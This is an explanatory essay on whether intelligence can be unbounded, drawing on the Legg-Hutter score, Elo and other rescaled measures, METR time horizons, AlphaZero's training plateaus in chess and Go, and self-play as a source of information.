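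An agent with the best average result can still do worse than others in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is answering yes, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. AIXI would presumably say yes and die, while a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

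No computer can run AIXI because, like Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can find. Even with such a method, the calculation would take far too long. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. For example, a program could contain a table of the moves AIXI would make in its first million steps, then act at random. Their version of the score gives very little weight to rewards in the distant future, so a program with a long enough table would score almost as high as AIXI. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody could work out what to put in it.

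On this measure, every computer program scores below AIXI, so there is an upper limit, but there is no best program because another always scores higher. Steady improvement may also require computing power to grow very rapidly, as Genewein and colleagues note it would for brute-force approximations of AIXI.

### Objections to the score

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In the toy example, a reference machine with the rules of chess built in might need only 1 bit to describe chess and 3 bits for the button game. The generalist's score would then fall to about 0.24 and the chess program's would rise to 0.5, reversing their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

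Legg and Hutter knew about this problem in 2007 but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed how much it can matter. They take an AIXI designed for one reference machine and construct another machine that gives, say, 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment. In that environment, this AIXI's first action leads to no further reward, and any other first action leads to the full reward. On the new machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, they can put almost any program near the top, including one that does nothing.

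They call these reference machines unnatural, which is fair, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice of machine affects learning as well as scores. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, which turned out to be false for some choices of weights. The score still has an upper limit whichever machine we choose, but we have no firm basis for saying which agents are close to it.

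*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the weights given to each environment need some other justification.

It is also unclear why an average over all computable worlds should matter to people who live in one of them. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and accept that a more specialised method, such as training a large neural network, might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. Researchers could restrict the score to tasks that people care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The original theory also leaves out worlds that contain a second AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and so is any world that contains it.

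No one can look up a person's universal intelligence score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward. The score can help us reason about what a limit could mean, but we can't use it to measure how far people or current AI systems are from one.

### Rescaling chess skill

Even when everyone agrees on the task, whether skill has a limit can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play exists in this world, so he lets skill *I* run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. He then considers a second measure, 1/(1 − *I*), which ranks players in the same order but grows without limit as *I* approaches 1.

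| Skill *I* | Rescaled skill 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | Infinite |

Suppose a chess program improves steadily and reaches perfect play after a year. Its skill rises in a straight line and stops at 1 on the first scale, but grows towards infinity on the second as the year ends. The program and its moves are the same whichever scale we use.

Rescaling can also turn an unbounded measure into a bounded one. If a measure *J* starts at 1 and rises without limit, 1 − 1/*J* rises too but never reaches 1. A graph that climbs towards infinity or levels off is therefore not enough to show whether intelligence is bounded.

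Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because he considers a program with a skill of 0.501 only slightly more intelligent than one with 0.5, and doesn't consider a perfect player infinitely more intelligent than a very weak one. This is reasonable, but it relies on intuition about which steps are equal. The second scale can have an equally ordinary meaning. If *I* is the share of games a player completes without a mistake, 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of games it takes the player to make a mistake. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would be hardly noticeable to someone who watches chess for fun, but it would make losses ten times rarer for someone who loses a fortune whenever the program makes a mistake.

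Hutter suggests that in a society of agents that were all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survived, much as split seconds decide a race. So even if the score has a limit, small gains near that limit could still have large consequences.

### Elo ratings

Chess players already have a standard scale, the Elo rating. It predicts a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

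*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

*E* is the expected score of player 1, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent.

We can write the same prediction without Elo ratings by giving each player a strength *s*:

*E* = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂), where *R* = 400 × log₁₀ *s*

A player with ten times an opponent's strength should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. The Elo difference between two players is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength ratio, so every 400 points added to a player's rating multiplies their strength by ten.

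Chess programs historically gained about 50 rating points a year. A program that started at 2,000 and improved at that rate would progress as follows.

| Years | Elo rating | Strength compared with the start | Expected score against its original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

This progress is linear when measured by rating, exponential when measured by strength, and almost stopped when measured by expected score. The philosopher Toby Ord complains that papers describe chess AI as improving "only" linearly when they could just as well have called the improvement exponential. He thinks it is unclear which description is better (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

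The computer scientist Ed Felten thinks the Elo rating is the natural scale for chess performance. He had used the straight-line rise in computers' Elo ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing power can produce much slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that he should have used strength, which he calls "ExpElo". In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, he agrees that the two scales make identical predictions. But Arpad Elo proposed his system long before the debate over measuring AI, and chess officials chose it for rating people. The US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Felten asks why we should use a different scale for machines.

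His argument has some force, because the officials had no stake in the debate about AI. But they wanted a convenient way to classify human players. Equal classes within the human range don't show that a 200-point gain means the same thing far above that range, or that Elo measures intelligence rather than results.

One reader, Sami Liedes, replied to Felten that we can only rank players from worst to best, so any numbers we attach are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but maintained that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a system misidentifies. Error rates have a plain meaning, but they don't solve the problem of scale, because a fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is both a drop of 0.9 percentage points and a tenfold improvement.

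Felten's stronger point is that chess ability has a ceiling on both of his scales. Suppose a program fails to choose the best move 1 per cent of the time, and each player makes 50 moves in a game. The program makes one such mistake every two games on average, so Felten assumes it plays about half its games perfectly. It should at least break even against a perfect player in those games, which gives it a score of at least 25 per cent even if it loses all the others. That puts the perfect player less than 200 points above it. He cites an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play, which in the table's terms is 10,000 times the original program's strength.

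This works only because imperfect players sometimes avoid losing to a perfect one. If a perfect player won every game against imperfect players, its expected score would be 100 per cent, and the Elo formula would require an infinite rating difference. Elo ratings can therefore go to infinity even in a game that has a best strategy.

### When only the measure goes to infinity

Ord defines two measures as "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. Elo ratings and strength are similar because Elo is a logarithm of strength, and the logarithm of a number grows without limit if the number does. The same progress can be linear in Elo and exponential in strength, but it has a limit on both measures or on neither. Hutter's two measures are not similar, because one stops at 1 while the other goes to infinity.

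Some of Ord's equations for AI that improves itself predict infinite ability within a finite time. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. To interpret these equations, Ord borrows a distinction from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, the mathematics broke down at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity was an artefact of Schwarzschild's coordinates and disappeared in others. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity. He calls the one at the centre of the black hole an essential singularity, because it remains whatever coordinates are used.

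Ord's example from AI is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that does one task an hour and gets 99 per cent of them right fails about once every 100 hours. At 99.9 per cent it fails about once every 1,000 hours. At 100 per cent the time between failures is infinite, but this singularity is in the measure, and the system itself has only become reliable. These are the numbers in Hutter's table, with reliability in place of chess skill. Ord points out that a system can always get the right answer, though many never quite manage it.

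Perfect reliability would be hard to confirm. A system that fails at 1 per cent of tasks has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 in a row, so a tester who saw 300 successes couldn't confidently rule out that failure rate. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take millions of tasks.

A measure can also go to infinity because it leaves out part of intelligence. Ord considers a system with unlimited effective computing power, which combines hardware speed with software efficiency. Many problems would become easy for it. But recent AI has improved largely by training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks without such a check. If so, a system with infinite effective computing power could still be worse than people at some things.

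### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of general AI ability, is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Ord, time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Because tasks have no maximum length, this growth can look like evidence that AI ability has no limit.

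Ord treats the time horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. Then a system with a time horizon of *h* hours has a success rate of 2^(−8/*h*) on an eight-hour task.

| Time horizon | Success rate on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 93.3% |
| 800 hours | 99.3% |
| Infinite | 100% |

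In this simple model, the horizon grows a hundredfold while the success rate less than doubles. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR uses, which are mostly routine professional tasks at a computer, however long they were. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity, or the ability to keep learning or to learn from few examples. Another system might also be much more capable at the same kind of work, solving far harder problems with far less computing power.

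The comparison with failure times probably understates what a longer horizon involves. A month-long project may need planning that no one-hour task requires, so a system can't necessarily get from one to the other just by making fewer mistakes. The growth in time horizons is good evidence that AI has improved a lot at this kind of work, but poor evidence that ability has no upper limit, because the measure would go to infinity even if only the last fraction of a per cent in reliability was left to gain. METR's tasks also only go up to 16 hours of human time, and METR says the current version of its measure can't estimate longer horizons.

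### Tasks, scale and resources

Anyone who claims that intelligence is unbounded has to specify the tasks. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, so no superintelligence could play it better than a careful child. Adding more games of this kind to a fixed list doesn't remove the limit, but letting the list keep growing does, because someone can always add a harder task. Hutter points out that it is easy to design a game that even a computer made from all the matter in the accessible universe couldn't play perfectly. He thinks the real world may be rich enough for intelligence to be unbounded.

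Even if we can only rank systems from worst to best, as Liedes suggested, we can still ask whether there is a best possible one. In chess there is, namely a player that plays perfectly, but among computer programs ranked by the Legg-Hutter score, there is always a better one. A ranking doesn't show whether the improvements are worth having, since they could become too small to notice. To find that out, we need a scale with units we already care about, such as the number of years it takes to develop a vaccine.

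The claim also has to specify the resources. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave them out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's ratio divides by prior knowledge and experience, so a system that needed less of either would score as more intelligent.

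With fixed resources, there is always a best system on any given measure. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and one of them must score at least as high as all the others. The claim that intelligence is unbounded therefore makes sense only if resources can grow, and intelligence may then grow only as fast as they do. Ord notes that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Even if an intelligence powered by the whole galaxy would be greater than one powered by the sun, it would take a very long time to build.

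A claim that specified all three could be modest. Someone might predict, for example, that no chess program running on an ordinary laptop, with one minute per move, will ever score more than 60 per cent against today's best program under the same conditions, and a single match could prove them wrong.

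## Why does AlphaZero's playing strength level off?

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It is the best-measured case of a machine that passed the human level and then almost stopped improving. Its ratings rose steeply early in training and then flattened. In some simpler games, similar programs stop improving because they have reached perfect play. In chess and Go, at least part of the flattening has other causes.

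### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes how each improves the other. The network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each move, to suggest what to play, and a value *v*, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters are random at first, so its early output is worthless.

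Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves with a high probability, good average results in earlier simulations and few visits so far. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the line.

Suppose the network gives capturing with the queen a probability of 0.7 and a quiet defensive move 0.3. Most early simulations explore the capture, but the opponent can trap the queen a few moves later. As simulations reach those positions, the capture's average value falls, and later simulations explore the defensive move more often. If 600 of the 800 simulations explore the defensive move, the search raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.75 and lowers the capture's from 0.7 to 0.25.

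AlphaZero picks its move at random according to these new probabilities, and plays on until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for positions from many games:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is the squared error in the predicted result. In the sum, *π*ₐ is the search's probability for move *a* and *p*ₐ is the network's. The sum's contribution to the loss is smallest when the two match. In the example, this contribution falls from 0.99 to 0.56 as the network's probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.75. The term *c*‖*θ*‖² discourages very large values of the network's parameters, *θ*.

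The adjusted network makes the next searches stronger, so the next games are better and provide better training data. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the same loop in *AlphaGo Zero*, a post about an earlier program that played only Go, and explain that each round improves that program by a small amount.

The training loop makes progress only while the search finds better moves than the network suggests. The two may agree because the moves are already perfect, or because 800 simulations are too few to expose a mistake. The network can also be too small to learn from the corrections, and it gets none for kinds of position that never come up in its games. Or the program may still be improving in ways that barely affect its rating.

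### The training curves

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. They plotted each copy's rating during training, based on games played at one second per move, then played longer matches against champion programs.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Total training | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
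| Shogi | Elmo, after 2 hours | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The AlphaGo Zero version in the final match had trained for three days.

The flattening is easiest to see in chess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 steps and then trained for another 400,000. In the final match it scored 57 per cent, a lead of only 52 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the match allowed much more thinking time than the games used to plot the curve.

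The size of the lead also depends on the conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier 100-game match against Stockfish, which AlphaZero won with 28 wins and 72 draws, a lead of 100 Elo points. Critics complained that Stockfish had to spend a minute on every move, however obvious, and had too little memory for its hardware. The 2018 match used a normal tournament clock.

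AlphaZero reached a similar strength every time the researchers repeated the training, so the leveling off wasn't an accident of one run. But every run used the same network design and the same search, so any limit caused by either would have affected all the runs.

### Games with a known ceiling

Some games are small enough for computers to work out perfect play, so researchers can check whether a program whose strength has leveled off is playing perfectly. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared the best with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of those sizes.

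Each run started with random play and improved until it levelled off. The best agents played as well as MoHex, so Hex itself can't have been what stopped the runs that levelled off lower. Jones looked at the best result for each amount of computing. Until agents approached perfect play, ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of their games.

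Jones points out that a simple game gives the same odds. If one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins, the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps training is a little like collecting strategies at random and playing the best one, though he says the odds may match by coincidence.

Adding one row and one column to a Hex board multiplies the computing needed for perfect play by seven. On a 9×9 board, one graphics card needed about three hours to come close to perfect play. If the pattern continued, the same card would need about 10 months for a 13×13 board and nearly 100,000 years for a 19×19 board, the size used in Go. Both figures extrapolate far beyond Jones's data, but they show how a ceiling on playing strength can exist and still take too much computing to reach.

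Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. They varied the size of the network and found that strength *s*, the quantity whose logarithm gives the Elo rating, followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

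*s* ∝ *N*^0.88 for Connect Four, and *s* ∝ *N*^0.87 for Pentago

A network with ten times as many parameters gained about 350 Elo points. In Connect Four, these gains continued until the agents were within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly, after which larger networks made no difference. Pentago agents also levelled off near the strength of an almost perfect player. That player took its first 17 moves from a four-terabyte database of perfect play.

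Checkers is a larger game with a known solution. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced a proof that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) trained AlphaZero agents on checkers and on Oware, an African board game, and found that power laws held at least partly in both.

Chess is far too large to solve in the same way. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, while *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. Perfect play exists in these games too, but nobody can check AlphaZero against it.

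### Limits of the network and the search

In Go, DeepMind's experiments show that a better network could raise the plateau. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The first had a network of 20 blocks of layers and beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training. The second had 40 blocks, trained for 40 days and became stronger still. It won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

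The 40-day run doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger network, because it also had far more training. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained four network designs on the same games and combined each with the same search. Switching to a more modern type of layer added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added about another 600. The rules of Go and the training games hadn't changed, so the weaker results must have come from the network designs.

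More search helps too. AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. AlphaZero also played better chess and shogi when it had longer to think, so the level where its training curves flattened, measured at one second per move, can't have been the highest possible.

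Neumann and Gros suspect that DeepMind's networks were too small for the amount of computing used to train them. If the pattern from their small games applied to chess, shogi and Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of computing. They haven't tested this, and DeepMind used a different type of network on much more complicated games. But their explanation fits the long, nearly flat ends of DeepMind's curves, because in their experiments the best way to use a fixed amount of computing was to train a larger network and stop well before its playing strength levelled off.

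A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so it can examine fewer positions in a given time. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same computing budget per move, the largest networks played worse than the trend predicted. Jones found that training and search could substitute for each other in Hex, where ten times as much training made up for cutting search to about one-fifteenth.

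### Positions that self-play misses

AlphaZero learns only from positions that come up in its own games, and some come up much more often than others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* shows that the frequency of positions in board games follows a power law. In the simplest such law, the thousandth most common position appears one-thousandth as often as the most common. A network can therefore get a lot of practice at typical positions and very little at unusual ones.

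AlphaGo Zero's knowledge had some surprising gaps. For example, human beginners soon learn about ladders, zigzag chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones until the stones run out of room. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, after mastering much subtler ideas.

A stronger demonstration came from KataGo, a Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. Their program, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe from capture. People could learn the trick and use it without a computer, and it still worked against versions of KataGo that had trained to resist it.

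Self-play is bad at finding mistakes like this because both sides are the same program. If the program misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side attacks it, and the network never gets a game result that would correct the mistake. The program's rating won't reflect the mistake either if its usual opponents make it too. KataGo can therefore be much stronger than people in ordinary games while still being far from perfect play.

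DeepMind did look for such gaps. It added random noise to AlphaZero's move choices in training so that the program would try more positions. It also started matches from common openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one, so its skill wasn't confined to a few openings. But Stockfish was trying to play good chess in those matches, while Wang and Gleave's program succeeded by looking for positions that a normal opponent would have no reason to create.

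A rating can also keep rising after progress has stopped. Jones points out that Elo ratings assume that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose instead that three versions of a program are like rock, paper and scissors, and each beats the one before it 64 per cent of the time. If testers compare each new version only with the previous one, they add 100 points every time, even when the fourth version is identical to the first. In a 2020 Go forum thread called *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a player called moha warned that the self-play rating of Leela Zero, then at about 16,000, could keep climbing long after the program stopped improving.

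### How draws hide progress in chess

Most experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. An engine doesn't need to find the best move every time to draw with a perfect player, because several moves may keep the game level. It loses only if it makes a mistake that turns a draw into a loss.

This makes ratings bunch together near the top. Suppose a perfect player wins 5 per cent of its games against an engine and draws the other 95 per cent. Its score is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525, and its rating lead is:

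400 × log₁₀(0.525 / 0.475) ≈ 17 points

The lead grows quickly if the engine loses more often.

| Perfect player wins | Draws | Score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.525 | 17 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.600 | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.750 | 191 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.900 | 382 |

In the top row, an engine that eliminated every remaining mistake would gain only 17 points, too few to notice on a graph that runs from 0 to 4,000.

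Draws probably also explain why AlphaZero seems less superhuman at chess than at other games. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), the computer scientist Ken Regan compares DeepMind's ratings with those of the best human players.

| Game | DeepMind's program | Lead over the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Under 3,500 | Less than 700 |
| Shogi | Nearly 4,500 | Over 1,500 |
| Go | 5,185 | Over 1,500 |

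Testers can reveal hidden differences in playing strength by starting games from positions that favour one side. Many of the openings in the 2016 computer championship were unbalanced in this way, and both AlphaZero and Stockfish lost more games from them. A rating curve that is flat for games from the normal starting position might therefore rise again with different openings.

### How high can a chess rating go?

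Regan also estimated that perfect play would be rated about 3,600, a figure Ed Felten used to argue that chess ability has a ceiling. Regan assumes that a slightly randomised version of a leading engine would score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any opponent, however good. A 15 per cent score corresponds to a rating gap of 301 points, and a 10 per cent score to a gap of 382. Stockfish was then rated 3,226 on the scale Regan prefers, which puts perfect play between about 3,530 and 3,610.

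The calculation is sound, but the 10 to 15 per cent figure is a guess. In a comment on Regan's post, Peter Gerdes objected that there may be many ways to play perfectly. When several moves preserve a draw, a player who knows the opponent's habits could choose the one most likely to provoke a mistake. Such a player would win more games and have a higher rating than one who chose among those moves at random. Regan replied that his estimate covers opponents of this kind, and that anyone could refute it by building a program that scored over 90 per cent against the randomised engine.

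Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, gives a higher figure in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He argues that no player will ever get past about 4,000, because at that level an opponent of similar strength can always steer the game to a draw. He doesn't show how he arrived at 4,000, and much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions. One reader replied that around 2010 he had estimated the ceiling at about 3,800, based on how draws between engines became more common as their ratings and thinking time increased. That reader now thinks 3,700 may be closer.

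Comparing these figures with today's engines requires using the same rating list. In December 2017, Stockfish was rated 3,226 on the list for the main computer championship, but a version of it was rated more than 3,400 on CCRL, a list run by volunteers. By 2025, Stockfish's CCRL rating was between 3,600 and 3,700. Regan's estimate uses the championship's lower scale, so these higher ratings don't refute it. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was at about 2,840 in 2025, roughly 800 points behind. With that gap, he could expect to score about one point in 100 games, although this is only approximate because engines and people get their ratings from separate groups of opponents.

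Friedel's argument about draws suggests a rating ceiling below 4,000. If Stockfish is at 3,650, a perfect player at 4,000 would score 88 per cent against it. To score that much without losing, the perfect player would have to win about three-quarters of the games, so Stockfish would be very bad at holding a draw. If the perfect player won only 5 per cent and drew the rest, the ceiling would be 3,667. Two engines can draw because neither can exploit the other's mistakes, so the frequent draws between engines don't establish that the lower figure is more likely.

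In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten expected chess ratings to stop rising within a few years. CCRL's top ratings have risen by roughly 200 points since then, though more slowly than the historical rate of 50 points a year. AlphaZero's lead over the 2016 version of Stockfish was only 50 to 100 points, so later engines have probably overtaken it. If so, AlphaZero levelled off below the highest strength possible in chess.

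### Measuring the distance to perfect play in Go

Go players also measure differences in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. Each stone is worth about 14 points of the final score and corresponds to a difference of about one rank.

In the forum thread, gennan uses European records to convert stones into Elo points, estimating that a rank is about 50 points wide among weak club players, 100 among strong amateurs and 200 among the very best amateurs. Stronger players are more consistent, so the same advantage decides more of their games. At 200 points per rank, AlphaGo Zero's lead of about 1,500 points over the best humans would be worth seven or eight stones, or fewer if ranks keep getting wider. In the same thread, moha thinks perfect play is unlikely to be more than a few stones above the best programs of 2020.

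They also estimate the maximum number of Elo points that could remain, using much the same reasoning as Felten did for chess. A player who makes a one-point mistake in every second game and otherwise plays perfectly would lose an average of half a point per game and be about 200 Elo points below a perfect opponent. By this reasoning, one point is worth at most 400 Elo points, and a full rank of 14 points is worth at most 5,600.

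Another forum member, lightvector, found a good counterexample in chess. A chess game has only three possible results, so by the same reasoning the worst player and the best could be at most about 800 Elo points apart. But a casual player and a grandmaster are about 1,400 points apart. The reasoning fails because players can make small errors that don't change the result under perfect play but make a serious mistake more likely later. He still thinks the Elo range in Go is finite, but suspects that each of the last few points of the score could correspond to much more than 400 Elo points.

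In Go, a program might gain hundreds of Elo points by improving its score by a point or two per game, so its rating could keep rising steeply when there was little left to improve on the board. In chess, draws can make the curve look flat while an engine is still eliminating mistakes. The estimates for Go come from amateurs' calculations and opinions rather than a controlled study. They describe ordinary games and don't cover positions like the rings that defeated KataGo, where a program can lose far more than a few points.

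### When is a plateau a ceiling?

The Connect Four result is convincing because Neumann and Gros increased the size of the networks until it made no further difference, and compared the best agents with a perfect player. DeepMind's chess and Go programs don't meet either standard, because they still benefited from better networks or more search, and there is no perfect player to compare them with.

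Chess has a partial substitute, because computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Regan suggests testing AlphaZero on those positions. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and in 2017 no program could find many of those moves without looking them up. A program could fail this test and still be almost unbeatable in normal games, which rarely reach such positions.

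Chess and Go have a finite number of positions, so there must be a limit to how well they can be played. But nothing in AlphaZero's training loop refers to how well people play, and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, improved smoothly past the human level. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its rating eventually levelled off more than 1,500 points above the best humans, so the limit in Go must be at least that high. A plateau in a program's rating is therefore weak evidence that it has reached the limit of the game, and no evidence that the limit is close to the human level.

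## Can a system learn more from self-play than the rules contain?

The rules of chess fit in a short program, and AlphaZero's training method is also simple to describe. DeepMind gave AlphaZero no human games to learn from, yet it became better than every human, and what it learned takes megabytes to store. This is puzzling because, according to the standard theories of information, computation can't add information to its input. If those theories are complete, a system should learn very little from self-play.

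### Information when time doesn't matter

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by surprise. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits, and a certainty carries none. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the starting position. The answer isn't random, so in Shannon's theory it carries no information, even though nobody knows what it is.

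A related result, the data-processing inequality, covers what we can learn about the world from data. If *X* is some data about a fact *W*, and a computer works out *Y* from *X* alone, then:

information in *Y* about *W* ≤ information in *X* about *W*

Suppose a photograph of a coin toss is so blurred that the best possible guess about the result is right 90 per cent of the time. The photograph carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Software may make the picture easier to read, but only new evidence, such as a second photograph, can add to that information.

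Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a file, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The Legg-Hutter score uses the same idea to weight environments. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then:

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + a constant

AlphaZero's trained network therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the rules, the training method and the starting point for its random numbers could reproduce it. Even a table of the best move in every chess position would have a low complexity. A short program could generate it by following every line of play to the end, although the table would be far too large for any computer to finish.

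Both theories are correct, but neither accounts for how long a computation takes. The number 8,051 contains everything needed to find its two prime factors, yet most people still learn something when they hear that the factors are 83 and 97. Similarly, the rules of chess determine perfect play but don't make it easy to find. AlphaZero's network is a compact, imperfect summary of what a very long computation revealed about the game, and it lets the program evaluate new positions quickly.

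*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns that emerged in AlphaZero's neural network during training. Since AlphaZero had never seen a human game, people and the program must have found some of the same consequences of the rules independently.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It is how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data.

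To calculate it, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*. They choose the program *P*\* that minimises this total:

length of *P* + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*))

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data *X* using the program. Epiplexity is the length of *P*\*, and the remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that looks random to this learner.

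For example, three programs might describe the same million bits of data.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left to specify | Total | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| Uses common patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 | Yes |
| Runs the exact rule behind the data | 500 | 0 | 500 | No |

For a learner with this time limit, the data have an epiplexity of 20,000 bits. A learner with enough time to run the exact rule would need only 500. The learner with less time has more to learn because it can't run the exact rule within its limit.

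Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | Behaviour | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
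| 15 | Repeats regularly | Models soon predicted it perfectly, with little to learn |
| 30 | Looks random | Models made no progress |
| 54 | Produces complex but partly predictable patterns | Models kept improving and learned a lot of structure |

The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither length nor computation determines how much there is to learn from a rule. Chess and Go seem to resemble rule 54, because AlphaZero kept finding useful patterns in them for a long time.

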